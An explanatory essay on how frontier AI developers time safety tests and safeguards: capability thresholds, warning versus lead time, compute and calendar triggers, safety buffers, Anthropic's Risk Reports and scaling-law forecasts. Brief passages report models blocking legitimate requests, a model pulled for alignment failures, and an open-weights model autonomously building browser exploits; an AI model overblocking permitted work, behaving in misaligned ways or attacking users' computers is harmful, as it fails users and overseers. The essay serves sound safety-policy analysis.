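# When AI Developers Should Update Safety Measures for New Models

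## What has to be timed, and why timing is hard

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind release a new one every few months, and each may be able to do dangerous things that its predecessor could not, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. Developers respond with safeguards, which are any measures that lower the risk from a model, from filtering dangerous requests to protecting the model itself against theft. Safeguards take time to build, and developers only partly know when new dangers will appear. They therefore have to decide when to test again and when to start strengthening their safeguards, usually before they know what the next model can do.

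Many developers have published rules for this in a frontier safety policy, which sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it does if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, dates the first such policy to September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and twelve had done so by December 2025.

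Nine of those twelve policies are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic, for instance, set one at the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI has two levels, which differ partly in timing. It must have working safeguards against misuse before it deploys a model at the "High" level, but a model at the "Critical" level requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

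### A model's life, stage by stage

A model begins in pretraining. The developer trains a very large neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and computer code. What comes out is a file of numbers, the weights, and whoever copies that file has the model, without any of the filters that the developer would have put around it. Protection of the weights is therefore the earliest safeguard to fall due. METR makes the point that merely possessing a model can be a risk if the model has hazardous capabilities and the company cannot keep thieves out. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a rule for this case. If the company had a model that required a higher security standard and could not yet meet the standard, it would watch the capabilities of later models during pretraining, and would pause if one of them drew level. (Anthropic has since replaced that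 version; METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.1.)

Reinforcement learning comes next. The developer sets the model tasks, scores its attempts and adjusts the weights to make better attempts more likely. This can turn a predictor of text into a system that writes software or works through a long job on its own, so dangerous abilities can grow considerably at this stage. Alignment training also happens here. It is meant to make the model behave as its developer intends, which includes refusing harmful requests.

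Refusals make capability tests harder to interpret. If a model declines to explain how to culture a pathogen, testers learn little about whether it could. More generally, a low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the test failed to draw it out. Developers therefore work on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available supporting software. Even then, OpenAI's policy is to treat any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

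A developer's own staff usually start using a model before any customer does, which is called internal deployment. Filters against malicious outsiders do little at this stage because outsiders don't have access yet. The safeguard that matters here is monitoring, meaning automated or human review of what people ask the model to do and what it does when it acts on the company's systems. OpenAI's policy covers important agents, which are models that carry out tasks with some independence, even if the company deploys them only internally. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house.

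Some models then go only to selected customers. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), on 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5.2 to organisations that pass its verification programmes. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer of the cybersecurity and biology safeguards. OpenAI has likewise limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. In a limited release, vetting customers partly replaces the filters that a general release would need.

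The misuse classifier has to work by general release, when the model opens to the public or to all paying customers. The classifier is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that reads requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. A developer needs to test the protections as well as the model. xAI, for example, required a model to answer fewer than one in twenty of a set of restricted biology and chemistry questions as a condition of deployment.

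A model's abilities can improve after release through better supporting software, more computing time per question or further training. OpenAI's policy also counts a new feature, such as customer fine-tuning, as a possible reason to reassess an old model. For new models, version numbers can understate how much has changed. A developer that saved its serious testing for whole-number releases would have missed GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as one of two successors to models already on sale. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reported that Astra was the company's first public model to reach "High" for AI self-improvement, the capacity to speed up the development of new AI. Both new models also stood at "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry, and OpenAI widened its monitoring and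 tightened its filters.

### Warning time and lead time

Two intervals decide whether a safeguard is ready. Lead time is the time the developer needs to build, test and switch on the safeguard. For a misuse classifier that means collecting examples of dangerous and harmless requests, training the program, letting testers try to get past it, and checking how often it stops people who have done nothing wrong. Warning time runs from the first usable sign that a model will cross a threshold to the moment the developer needs the safeguard. The safeguard is ready in time only if

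warning time ≥ lead time.

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to launch a model on 1 December. On 17 November, its testers find that the model gives novices real help with a biological weapon, which puts it over a threshold. The policy requires a classifier that takes four months to build. Warning time is two weeks and lead time is about seventeen weeks, so the classifier is ready on 17 March, about fifteen weeks after the planned launch.

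The developer can still avoid exposing the public by delaying the launch or by restricting the model to a few vetted customers until March. To launch on the original date with the classifier running, it would have had to start work on 1 August. The model may not have finished training by then, and nobody could have run the November test on it. The developer would have needed another reason to start, such as a forecast or a worrying result from an earlier model. OpenAI once published a result of the second kind when it judged that versions of its deep research system without safeguards were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Such a result gives useful warning if the company starts building safeguards then, but most of the warning time is lost if it waits for a model that has clearly crossed the threshold.

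The same test result also leaves a different amount of warning for each safeguard, because the developer needs them on different dates. Suppose staff at the invented company began using the model on 20 October. The November result then came four weeks too late for monitoring internal use, so the warning time was negative. It came even later for protecting the weights, because a thief could have taken a capable copy as soon as training produced one. Postponing the launch to March allows the classifier to be ready in time but doesn't help with the other two safeguards. A company that schedules every safeguard around its launch date can therefore be too late with internal monitoring and weight protection.

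Developers do sometimes postpone releases. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *AI #188* that OpenAI pulled the planned GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures and offered the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol. By METR's count, nine of the twelve written policies set conditions for stopping a deployment, and eight set conditions for stopping development. These clauses are worth having, but a developer relies on them when the two intervals have already failed to match.

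### Why the two errors are not alike

A developer that acts too late can expose people to harm. An experiment at the research institute Epoch AI suggests what that harm might look like. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Without human help, it worked backwards from published security fixes that had not yet reached users and built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to an attacker. The researchers ran the experiment offline, so it shows that the model has this ability but not that anyone was harmed, and they could not repeat the result with the Chrome browser.

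If customers can reach a model only through the developer's own servers, the developer can add a filter a month after release, but the filter can't undo what happened before then. The developer can't change copies of a model whose weights people have downloaded, so most of that model's safeguards have to be ready by general release.

When developers act too early, engineers can spend months on a protection the model turns out not to need, or one that addresses the wrong danger, and legitimate users find their work blocked. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2 triggers about 55% fewer safeguard blocks on legitimate requests than Fable 5.1 did. Without a base rate, we can't tell whether Fable 5.1 blocked one legitimate request in ten or one in ten thousand.

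Restricting a model too early can reduce safety as well as convenience, because it can block defenders. In testing, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, according to PYMNTS. A security team that fails the vetting, or never applies, cannot use the model to look for flaws in its own software, while an attacker can download GLM 5.3. Restricting early still seems safer in one respect, since a developer can loosen a filter later but cannot undo an attack. But a developer should also weigh how likely and how large the harm is from restricting too early and from restricting too late.

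### How fast models replace one another

Safety updates are harder to time because new levels of capability arrive quickly. Epoch AI tracks this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than fifty benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 models to take the lead up to June 2026. The median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and the longest after GPT-4's was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1.

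The hypothetical classifier takes four months to build. If the lead changes every seven weeks, it changes about twice in that time, so engineers start the safeguard for one model and put it into service for a later one.

The count somewhat exaggerates the turnover. Epoch AI records a change of leader whenever a new model's estimated score is higher, however small the difference. GPT-5 lost the top place after 61 days to GPT-5 Pro, which scored about half a point higher, although the margin of error on each score spanned at least nine points. Counting only clear differences would moderately lengthen several of the leads. The 17 changes also include some in which a company replaced its own model, as when GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5 and o1 overtook o1-mini. Globaia, a dashboard that uses the same index, counts 12 changes between companies over a longer period.

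For a safety team, the interval between its own company's releases may be more useful, and it is also short. According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 259 days later, in April 2026, with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in between. That is a new main version about every nine weeks, excluding specialised models such as the coding model GPT-5.3 Codex. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 to 4.8 at intervals of 73, 70 and 42 days. These dates show how often the question of updating safety measures recurs, but they don't measure warning time directly, because a developer has its model for some time before release and many new versions cross no threshold.

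Epoch has not published a newer median, though the lead has changed at least twice since its count. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra took the lead with a score of 166, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Fable 5.2 then took the lead on 9 November with 174. Astra's score stood at 169 by then, because Epoch recalculates its scores from time to time. Other indexes are similarly crowded at the top. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra entered that index in second place, behind Fable 5.2, when it came out on 17 November. It pushed down Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, then a week old.

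The steps in capability are uneven as well as frequent. Bogaart and colleagues point out that Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend for reasoning models, though they add that this is a single data point. A safety team that had planned for a step of ordinary size would have had a more capable model than it had prepared for, and less time than it thought.

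## Schedules and triggers for repeating safety tests

Some safety tests, such as an automated set of biology questions, are quick enough to run on every new version of a model. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a Frontier Model Forum report on industry practice, notes that a study in which novices attempt laboratory work with and without the model's help takes much longer and needs human experts. New versions arrive every few weeks, so developers need a rule for when to repeat the slow tests.

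The published rules for when to repeat safety tests are based on growth in effective compute, the calendar, or an event such as a release. Effective compute is the computation used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method gets the same result with a third of the computation, a model trained with that method and the original amount of computation has three times the effective compute. A compute trigger requires new tests whenever effective compute has grown by a set multiple since the last tested model.

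### The early rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, adopted in December 2023, set a tight compute trigger for repeating tests. OpenAI promised to test before, during and after training, often enough to catch any non-trivial change in capability. This included testing for every increase of more than 2x in effective compute and every major algorithmic breakthrough, according to the passage METR quoted in March 2025.

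Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required repeating safety tests every three months. The company missed this deadline once, by three days. In the policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) says staff used the extra days to improve elicitation, which made the tests better. When the company rewrote the policy in October 2024, it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

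The second policy also had two stages. Anthropic first ran a preliminary assessment to see whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last fully tested model. A model qualified if it had at least 4x the effective compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Anthropic measured these improvements by calendar time because it had no better way to measure them.

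Naver, a South Korean internet company, aimed to test every quarter, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold, which computation could indicate. In the second version of its framework, Google DeepMind instead planned "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold, set to trigger if a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests.

### From multiples to months

How often a compute trigger requires a test depends on how fast effective compute grows. Suppose a developer uses five times as much training computation each year and its algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 5 × 3 = 15 times a year. If the growth is steady, the time in months to reach a multiple *k* is

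t = 12 × ln(k) / ln(15),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling takes about 3.1 months, and a fourfold increase takes 6.1.

The table repeats the calculation for other growth rates. The 9x and 81x rates come from an example in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic uses them to explain what it means by AI doubling the rate of progress. If computation and algorithms each contribute 3x in a normal year, total growth is 9x, and a year at double speed brings two years' growth, or 9 × 9 = 81x. The 15x and 30x rates are assumptions for illustration.

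| Growth in effective compute per year | Months to 2x | Months to 4x | Months to 6x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9x (3x computation, 3x algorithms) | 3.8 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| 15x (5x computation, 3x algorithms) | 3.1 | 6.1 | 7.9 |
| 30x (5x computation, 6x algorithms) | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| 81x (double the 9x rate of progress) | 1.9 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

If compute grows 15x a year, Anthropic's two conditions from 2024, a fourfold increase in compute and the passage of six months, are met within days of each other. At 16x a year they would coincide, because compute would grow fourfold every six months. The six-month limit is reached first if growth is slower than that, and the compute condition is met first if it is faster. Naver's two conditions are much further apart. Compute would have to grow about 1,300x a year (6 × 6 × 6 × 6) to increase sixfold within a quarter, so Naver's sixfold condition matters only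 when there is a sudden jump.

Jumps in effective compute are common, though, because developers train models in separate runs. For example, a 100-day run might end with ten times the effective compute of the last tested model. If computation accumulates evenly, the new model passes 2x around day 20, 4x around day 40 and 8x around day 80. Under a 2x rule, the developer tests on all three days. Under a 4x rule, it tests only on day 40, because the next trigger would be at 16x. The finished model then has 2.5 times the effective compute of the tested version, and only a separate trigger, such as release, would require another round of tests.

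Tests partway through a training run are also weaker evidence. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may learn little from benchmarking an early-stage model before fine-tuning, so a low score at that stage may only mean that the model can't yet follow instructions well.

The choice of comparison model also matters. Suppose a developer releases a series of updates to a tested model, each with 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. A rule that requires testing after a fourfold increase would never apply if the developer compared each update with its predecessor. If the developer instead compared each update with the last tested model, the fourth would require a test, because its effective compute would be about 5 times as high. Anthropic's 2024 rule used the last tested model, which is the better choice.

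### How large a safety buffer has to be

A developer that tests periodically needs a safety buffer, a margin between the test result that triggers action and the level of capability that is dangerous. If the developer waited for a result that showed actual danger, a model could pass one test comfortably and its successor could be dangerous before the next test.

Measured in effective compute, the buffer *B* is the dangerous level divided by the level that triggers action. In the worst case, a model scores just below the trigger, and the developer takes no action until the next test. Effective compute grows by a factor *G* in the meantime. The test may also have understated what the model could do, by a factor *E*, because elicitation was imperfect. And people may find ways to improve the model after the test, by a factor *P*. The buffer is large enough if

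B ≥ G × E × P.

With growth of 15x a year and tests every six months, *G* is about 3.9. Suppose that imperfect elicitation hides a factor of 1.5 and later improvements add a factor of 2. The buffer then has to be at least 3.9 × 1.5 × 2, or nearly 12x. Testing every three months cuts *G* to about 2, and the requirement to about 6x. (A developer that already counts later improvements in its rate of algorithmic progress shouldn't multiply by them again.)

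This assumes that the developer can hold its models back once a test result exceeds the trigger. If it keeps scaling and deploying during the four months it takes to build a classifier, *G* has to cover ten months of growth instead of six, and the buffer rises to about 29x. A developer with a long lead time therefore needs either to set a very early trigger or to be willing to wait.

Google DeepMind's second framework allowed the company to test more often or change the alert threshold if progress made the buffer inadequate. But more frequent tests take up more of specialists' time and may be hastier, as Anthropic found, while a lower threshold produces more false alarms.

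The formula is hard to apply. Anthropic's 2023 policy mentioned a 6x buffer, but when the company reviewed the policy's first year, it found that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer. Anthropic said it could not confidently predict with its techniques how much more scaling would be safe, so staff relied on observation and rough predictions. The company thought this posed minimal risk while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but accepted that it might need quantitative predictions later.

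The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that capabilities improve smoothly with effective compute. A sixfold increase might make a model slightly better at explaining laboratory methods, or it might enable the model to help novices through the one step they usually get wrong. The 12x figure is not a measured distance from danger, but the calculation is useful for showing how test intervals, lead times and buffers trade off.

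Imperfect elicitation is also hard to measure, because a developer usually learns how much a test missed only when someone tries harder. In the same review, Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, and best-of-N, which takes several answers and keeps the best. Anthropic thought it unlikely that the tests had seriously underestimated the model's abilities, but these methods were standard at the time, and an attacker who had stolen the weights could have used them.

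### Gains after training

The main weakness of compute triggers is that they can miss later improvements. Fine-tuning, better prompts and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in stages) can all make a model more capable with very little computation. METR cites a December 2023 paper on this by Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and Bas, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. If the title is right, a model can become notably more dangerous while its training computation hardly changes and never reaches a 2x or 4x trigger.

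Reinforcement learning poses the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 100 units of computation and uses another 10 for reinforcement learning. Total computation has risen to only 1.1 times the original, well short of even OpenAI's old 2x trigger, but the model may have gone from suggesting lines of code to completing a long security task on its own.

Developers could convert the improvement into effective compute by estimating how much extra pretraining would have had the same effect, but the answer depends on the task. The improvement might be equivalent to 8x the pretraining compute for programming and almost no extra compute for recalling facts about viruses. Log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, doesn't provide a common measure either, because reinforcement learning rewards completed tasks instead of accurate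 prediction. A safety team therefore can't use a single multiple to determine how far the model is from each threshold.

The Frontier Model Forum similarly advises that abilities such as computer use and extended reasoning may need separate tests, even if the model looks less capable on standard benchmarks.

Compute triggers are still useful for prompting early tests of very large training runs, and developers can plan for them because they know in advance how much computation they intend to use. But they can't be the only trigger for a model that improves substantially after pretraining. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was strengthening its safeguards across all stages of training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company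 had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it did this. OpenAI said the work had become more urgent because of an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Both reasons concern what the models could do rather than how much computation was used to train them.

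### The newer rules

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both moved towards using events and judgements about capability to decide when to repeat tests. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report doesn't address. According to the list that METR quotes, this includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, but includes incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) only if their capabilities have risen unexpectedly. OpenAI may also assess a version during development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk.

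In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of its approach, alongside a separate document on legal requirements. According to eWeek, OpenAI was preparing another version by August.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework, which METR quoted in December 2025, requires a risk assessment for the first external deployment of a new frontier model. Later versions of the same model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. To check for these changes, the company runs automated benchmarks and other capability tests, for example after a pretraining or post-training run. Testing after post-training picks up improvements from reinforcement learning even if they took little computation.

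Words like "plausible" and "material" leave the developer a lot of discretion. Two honest safety teams could disagree about whether a 5% gain on a programming benchmark is material, and a team under pressure to launch has a reason to decide that it isn't. A developer can reduce this discretion by setting a threshold score in advance. Magic, a company that builds coding models, chose 50% on a programming benchmark called LiveCodeBench. If a model exceeded that score at the end of a training run, Magic would have to add a full system of dangerous-capability tests to its policy before much further development. A fixed score leaves less room for interpretation, but it covers only what the benchmark measures, and a LiveCodeBench score is little evidence of what a model can do in biology.

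Developers can also combine triggers. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are not yet at the frontier, requires the full tests once a model passes a general capability threshold. The developer then repeats them at least every six months to catch post-training gains, before a model's first deployment, and for any model with at least 4x the effective compute of the last one tested. This seems the most sensible of the designs because each trigger covers a case the others miss. However, METR offers it only as an example and warns that the measures may not be adequate for the most advanced developers.

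### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic made a more thorough change in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, rather than with each new model. Each report assesses the danger from all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models together, along with some that only its staff use. The report describes how the models could contribute to a catastrophe, what the tests found, which safeguards are in place and how well they work. Anthropic must then estimate the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it.

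Under version 3.4, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis between scheduled reports when it releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. For an internal model, the deadline is 30 days after Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has analysed. The relevant risks are misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings and the automation of AI research.

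Anthropic could release a modestly improved model about seven months before a Risk Report covers it. Each report covers models up to a set date, which can be 30 days before publication, and a model released the day after that date may have to wait for the next report, published six months after the first. Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 all came out within 185 days of Opus 4.5, so three new versions could arrive in a single long reporting cycle. Anthropic would still have to publish an analysis if one of them were significantly more capable than the models it had already covered, but it makes that judgement itself.

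The 30-day period for an internal model also starts when Anthropic makes its determination, not when its staff start using the model. If the company takes two months to make it, it can publish in the third month and still be on time.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy covered internal models that posed significant additional risks under any of its thresholds, including those for weapons. Version 3.4 no longer covers an internal model because of greater ability in biology alone, though Anthropic can still include such a model voluntarily. The change is reasonable if the concern is misuse by customers, but less so if it is theft of the weights.

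In each report, Anthropic must also review the decisions it has made since the last one to use in-scope models internally, and say whether they still appear reasonable. This gives the company some reason to decide carefully, though the review comes too late to prevent any harm those decisions have already caused.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the policy's rewrite welcomed the Risk Reports and the end of some requirements that, in the writer's view, had distorted safety work. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is more critical. It calls the document "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" but counts the periodic reports among the promises that matter most. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic does not treat the goals in its separate safety roadmap as hard commitments. The reporting interval is firmer than those goals, and anyone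 can check whether Anthropic has kept to it.

### Should safety work be tied to releases?

Anthropic schedules its main safety report separately from its product launches. Many other rules tie safety reports to launches, and people disagree about which approach is better.

The argument against release deadlines for safety reports is that companies are in a hurry to release models and launches are already complicated. If a report must be finished before a launch can go ahead, there will be enormous pressure to finish it on the day, even if the work is poor. Safety researchers may also drop more valuable projects to get it done.

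The second objection is that a release deadline comes too late to cover internal use or theft of the weights. A company might also keep its most capable model for its own research and never release it, so the deadline would never apply. Requiring pre-release assessments could even encourage companies to do this to avoid the work. People inside the company may also start to believe that a model is safe as long as it hasn't been launched.

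Opponents of release deadlines prefer reports every quarter, or within about a month of a release, with a separate requirement for internal models that are well ahead of the public ones. Under this approach, a new model may be in use before anyone has reported on it, leaving the developer to rely on results from an older model. That can be acceptable if progress is gradual and the safeguards are somewhat stronger than current models require. Ideally, the safeguards would be strong enough for any model the company has a reasonable chance of training in the next six months. If effective compute grows 15x a year, that means a model with about four times as much, while growth of 81x a year means nine times as much and would probably require a shorter interval.

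Requiring the safety work before staff start using a model would put the deadline closer to the risk, but it would add to the time pressure, and companies would be reluctant to publish details of unannounced products. It is also becoming harder to say when internal use begins, since training and use overlap.

There is little evidence about rushed testing. Anthropic's late tests in 2024 show that a deadline can reduce quality, but that was a calendar deadline, which is what critics of release deadlines recommend. Missing a release deadline probably has worse consequences for the developer. Anthropic could take three more days and report the lapse afterwards, whereas delaying a launch by three days may upset customers and help a competitor.

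That cost is also the best argument for a release deadline. If a model can't go on sale until the tests are finished, everyone who wants to sell it has a reason to finish them, whereas a late quarterly report delays nothing. Outsiders can also see when a model is released, but they generally can't see when staff began using it. Release greatly increases the number of people who could misuse the model, and this can't be undone if the developer publishes the weights. The Frontier Model Forum lists the reversibility of a deployment among the factors that affect when to test.

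A release deadline also makes developers more likely to test the model that people will use. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* commits the company to publishing its findings with each frontier release, so readers can compare the results with the released product.

Separating testing from report writing would resolve much of the disagreement. Before developers expose anyone to the model, they need the results that determine whether the safeguards are good enough. The polished public report can come later, which takes some of the pressure off the writing. Under METR's template, the developer tests before first deployment, then has two weeks to publish its report once it has approved the report internally and the model is on sale.

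A requirement to finish testing before release doesn't cover internal use, and a calendar schedule may not either. Suppose a company's staff start using a model on 20 October, and the company plans to launch it on 1 December. A release deadline would allow six weeks of internal use before the tests are finished. If the company instead tests quarterly, on 1 October and 1 January, the first date may fall before the model is ready, and the second falls a month after launch. Unless internal use has its own trigger, the company spends those six weeks relying on October's results from an older model and on a buffer large enough to cover the difference between the two models.

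## Predicting a model from its training run

Besides using old test results, a developer can train much smaller models with the same methods, measure how they improve with more computation, and extend the trend to its next model. The forecast can be ready before the large training run ends, or even before it starts. Such forecasts can be accurate about how well the model will predict text, but they are much less reliable about what it will be able to do, which is what a safety team needs to know.

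### Fitting a scaling law

During pretraining, a model reads text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. If the model gave that token a 50% chance, the loss is 0.69, and if it gave it a 10% chance, the loss is 2.3. Researchers average this over text the model hasn't trained on to get the model's loss, or log-perplexity.

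Loss falls in a regular way as developers use more computation:

loss = a × (compute)^(−b) + c.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, which researchers usually approximate as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. The constant *c* is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no model can reliably guess a stranger's phone number from the words before it. The constant *a* is how far the loss is above *c* at one unit of compute, and *b* determines how quickly the loss falls toward *c* as compute increases.

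Suppose a developer plans a large run and counts its compute as 1. It first trains four small models, with a ten-millionth, a millionth, a hundred-thousandth and a ten-thousandth of that compute, and measures losses of 2.50, 2.09, 1.76 and 1.50. The loss drops by 0.41, 0.33 and 0.26 with each tenfold increase in compute, so each drop is roughly 79% of the one before. Reaching the large run's compute takes four more tenfold increases. If the pattern continues, the next drops will be 0.21, 0.16, 0.13 and 0.10, and the finished model will have a loss of about 0.90. In the formula, *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.5.

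A real developer would train more models and use software to find the best values of *a*, *b* and *c*. The forecast is sensitive to the shape of the curve. If each drop were 75% of the one before instead of 79%, the forecast would be 0.97. The small models also have to resemble the large one, so the curve may not apply if the developer changes the training data or network design for the large run.

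### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of this kind for GPT-4, which was then a frontier model. OpenAI wanted the forecast mainly because a run of that size is too expensive to tune by trial and error. Staff fitted the formula to models trained with the same methods and at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. Their prediction of GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data, was very close. They made it shortly after the run began, without using any partial results from it.

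Such forecasts are cheap because they use small runs. If the compute for a large run costs $100 million, a run with a ten-thousandth of that compute costs about $10,000.

OpenAI then tried to predict an ability. HumanEval is a benchmark in which a model writes short Python functions and software checks whether they work. The share of attempts that succeed is the pass rate, and OpenAI found that the average of its negative logarithm roughly follows another power law:

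average of −ln(pass rate) = α × (compute)^(−k),

where α and *k* are positive constants that OpenAI estimated from smaller models.

Suppose a model trained with a ten-thousandth of the large run's compute solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts, and a model trained with a thousandth solves it in 1%. The negative logarithms of these pass rates are 6.9 and 4.6, so ten times the compute divides the figure by 1.5. If this trend continues for three more tenfold increases, the figure falls to about 1.4, which means the large model would solve the problem in 26% of attempts, even though the small models almost never solve it.

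OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance on a set of problems by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It registered the predictions before training finished, so it couldn't adjust them to fit the result. After setting aside the 15 hardest problems, it sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for the others, except the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

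The 15 problems that OpenAI left out resemble dangerous capabilities more closely than the others do. The method works only if small models succeed at least occasionally, because a pass rate of zero gives no point on the curve. Measuring a pass rate of 0.1% takes thousands of attempts, which is feasible when software marks the answers. But if a human expert has to judge each attempt at a laboratory protocol, a developer can have perhaps a few dozen attempts judged, and will probably record zero for a small model that succeeds one time in a thousand.

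The trend in some abilities also reverses as models get larger. OpenAI gave the example of Hindsight Neglect, a task from a competition to find problems on which larger models do worse. The model has to say whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that the prompt first shows examples in which good bets won and bad bets lost. The model then sees a case where the outcome doesn't match the odds, such as a person who took a bet with a 95% chance of losing $100 and a 5% chance of winning $5, and won. The right answer is that the bet was a mistake. A model that has picked up the rule "winning means it was a good bet" gets this wrong, although the rule fits every example in the prompt.

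Performance on one task had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI presented this as evidence that some capabilities remain hard to predict. Anyone extrapolating from smaller models would have expected GPT-4 to do badly. A dangerous skill that seemed to fade with scale could falsely reassure a safety team in the same way.

### Why a smooth loss gives uneven abilities

Pass/fail scoring is one reason abilities can appear suddenly when loss improves gradually. If a network attack has 20 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the attack in about 1% of attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds in 12% of attempts, at 95% in 36%, and at 99% in 82%. (This assumes the model can't correct a mistake.) The model's skill at each step improves steadily, but a test that records only completed attacks shows almost no progress and then a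 steep rise.

Rylan Schaeffer and others argued in 2023 that many sudden gains are artefacts of this sort of scoring, and that a continuous measure, such as the probability a model gives to the correct answer, would show smooth progress. Snell, Wallace and colleagues disagree in part in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). They still saw sudden gains on two common benchmarks with a continuous measure, and they point out that in many practical settings the outcome people care about is itself all or nothing. That seems right for dangerous capabilities, because an attack that fails at step 19 doesn't get the attacker into the network. The 2023 argument still gives a safety team reason to score each step separately and watch for progress before the whole task succeeds.

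Multiple-choice questions have a subtler problem. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured the correlation between score and compute across the models in a family. A correlation of 1 would mean the score rose perfectly in step with compute.

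They began with the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, this measure's correlation with compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they counted only the probabilities of the listed answers and rescaled them to add up to 100%, a routine step in scoring, the share of questions above 0.75 fell to 40%. It fell further when they marked each answer as right or wrong.

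A model's score on a multiple-choice question also depends on how it divides probability among the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 40% on a question with four choices. If it spreads the other 60% evenly, each wrong answer gets 20%, so the model chooses correctly and scores 1. If it puts the whole 60% on one wrong answer, it chooses that answer and scores 0. To predict the score, a developer would have to predict how the probability the model gives each wrong answer changes with scale.

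Schaeffer and colleagues say these shifts don't cancel out when researchers average over many questions. Replacing right-or-wrong marking with the Brier score, which gives partial credit based on the model's probabilities, didn't solve the problem either. They suggest fitting a separate trend for each wrong answer to each question, but they aren't sure this would work, because the probability of the wrong answers can vary by several orders of magnitude for a given probability of the correct one.

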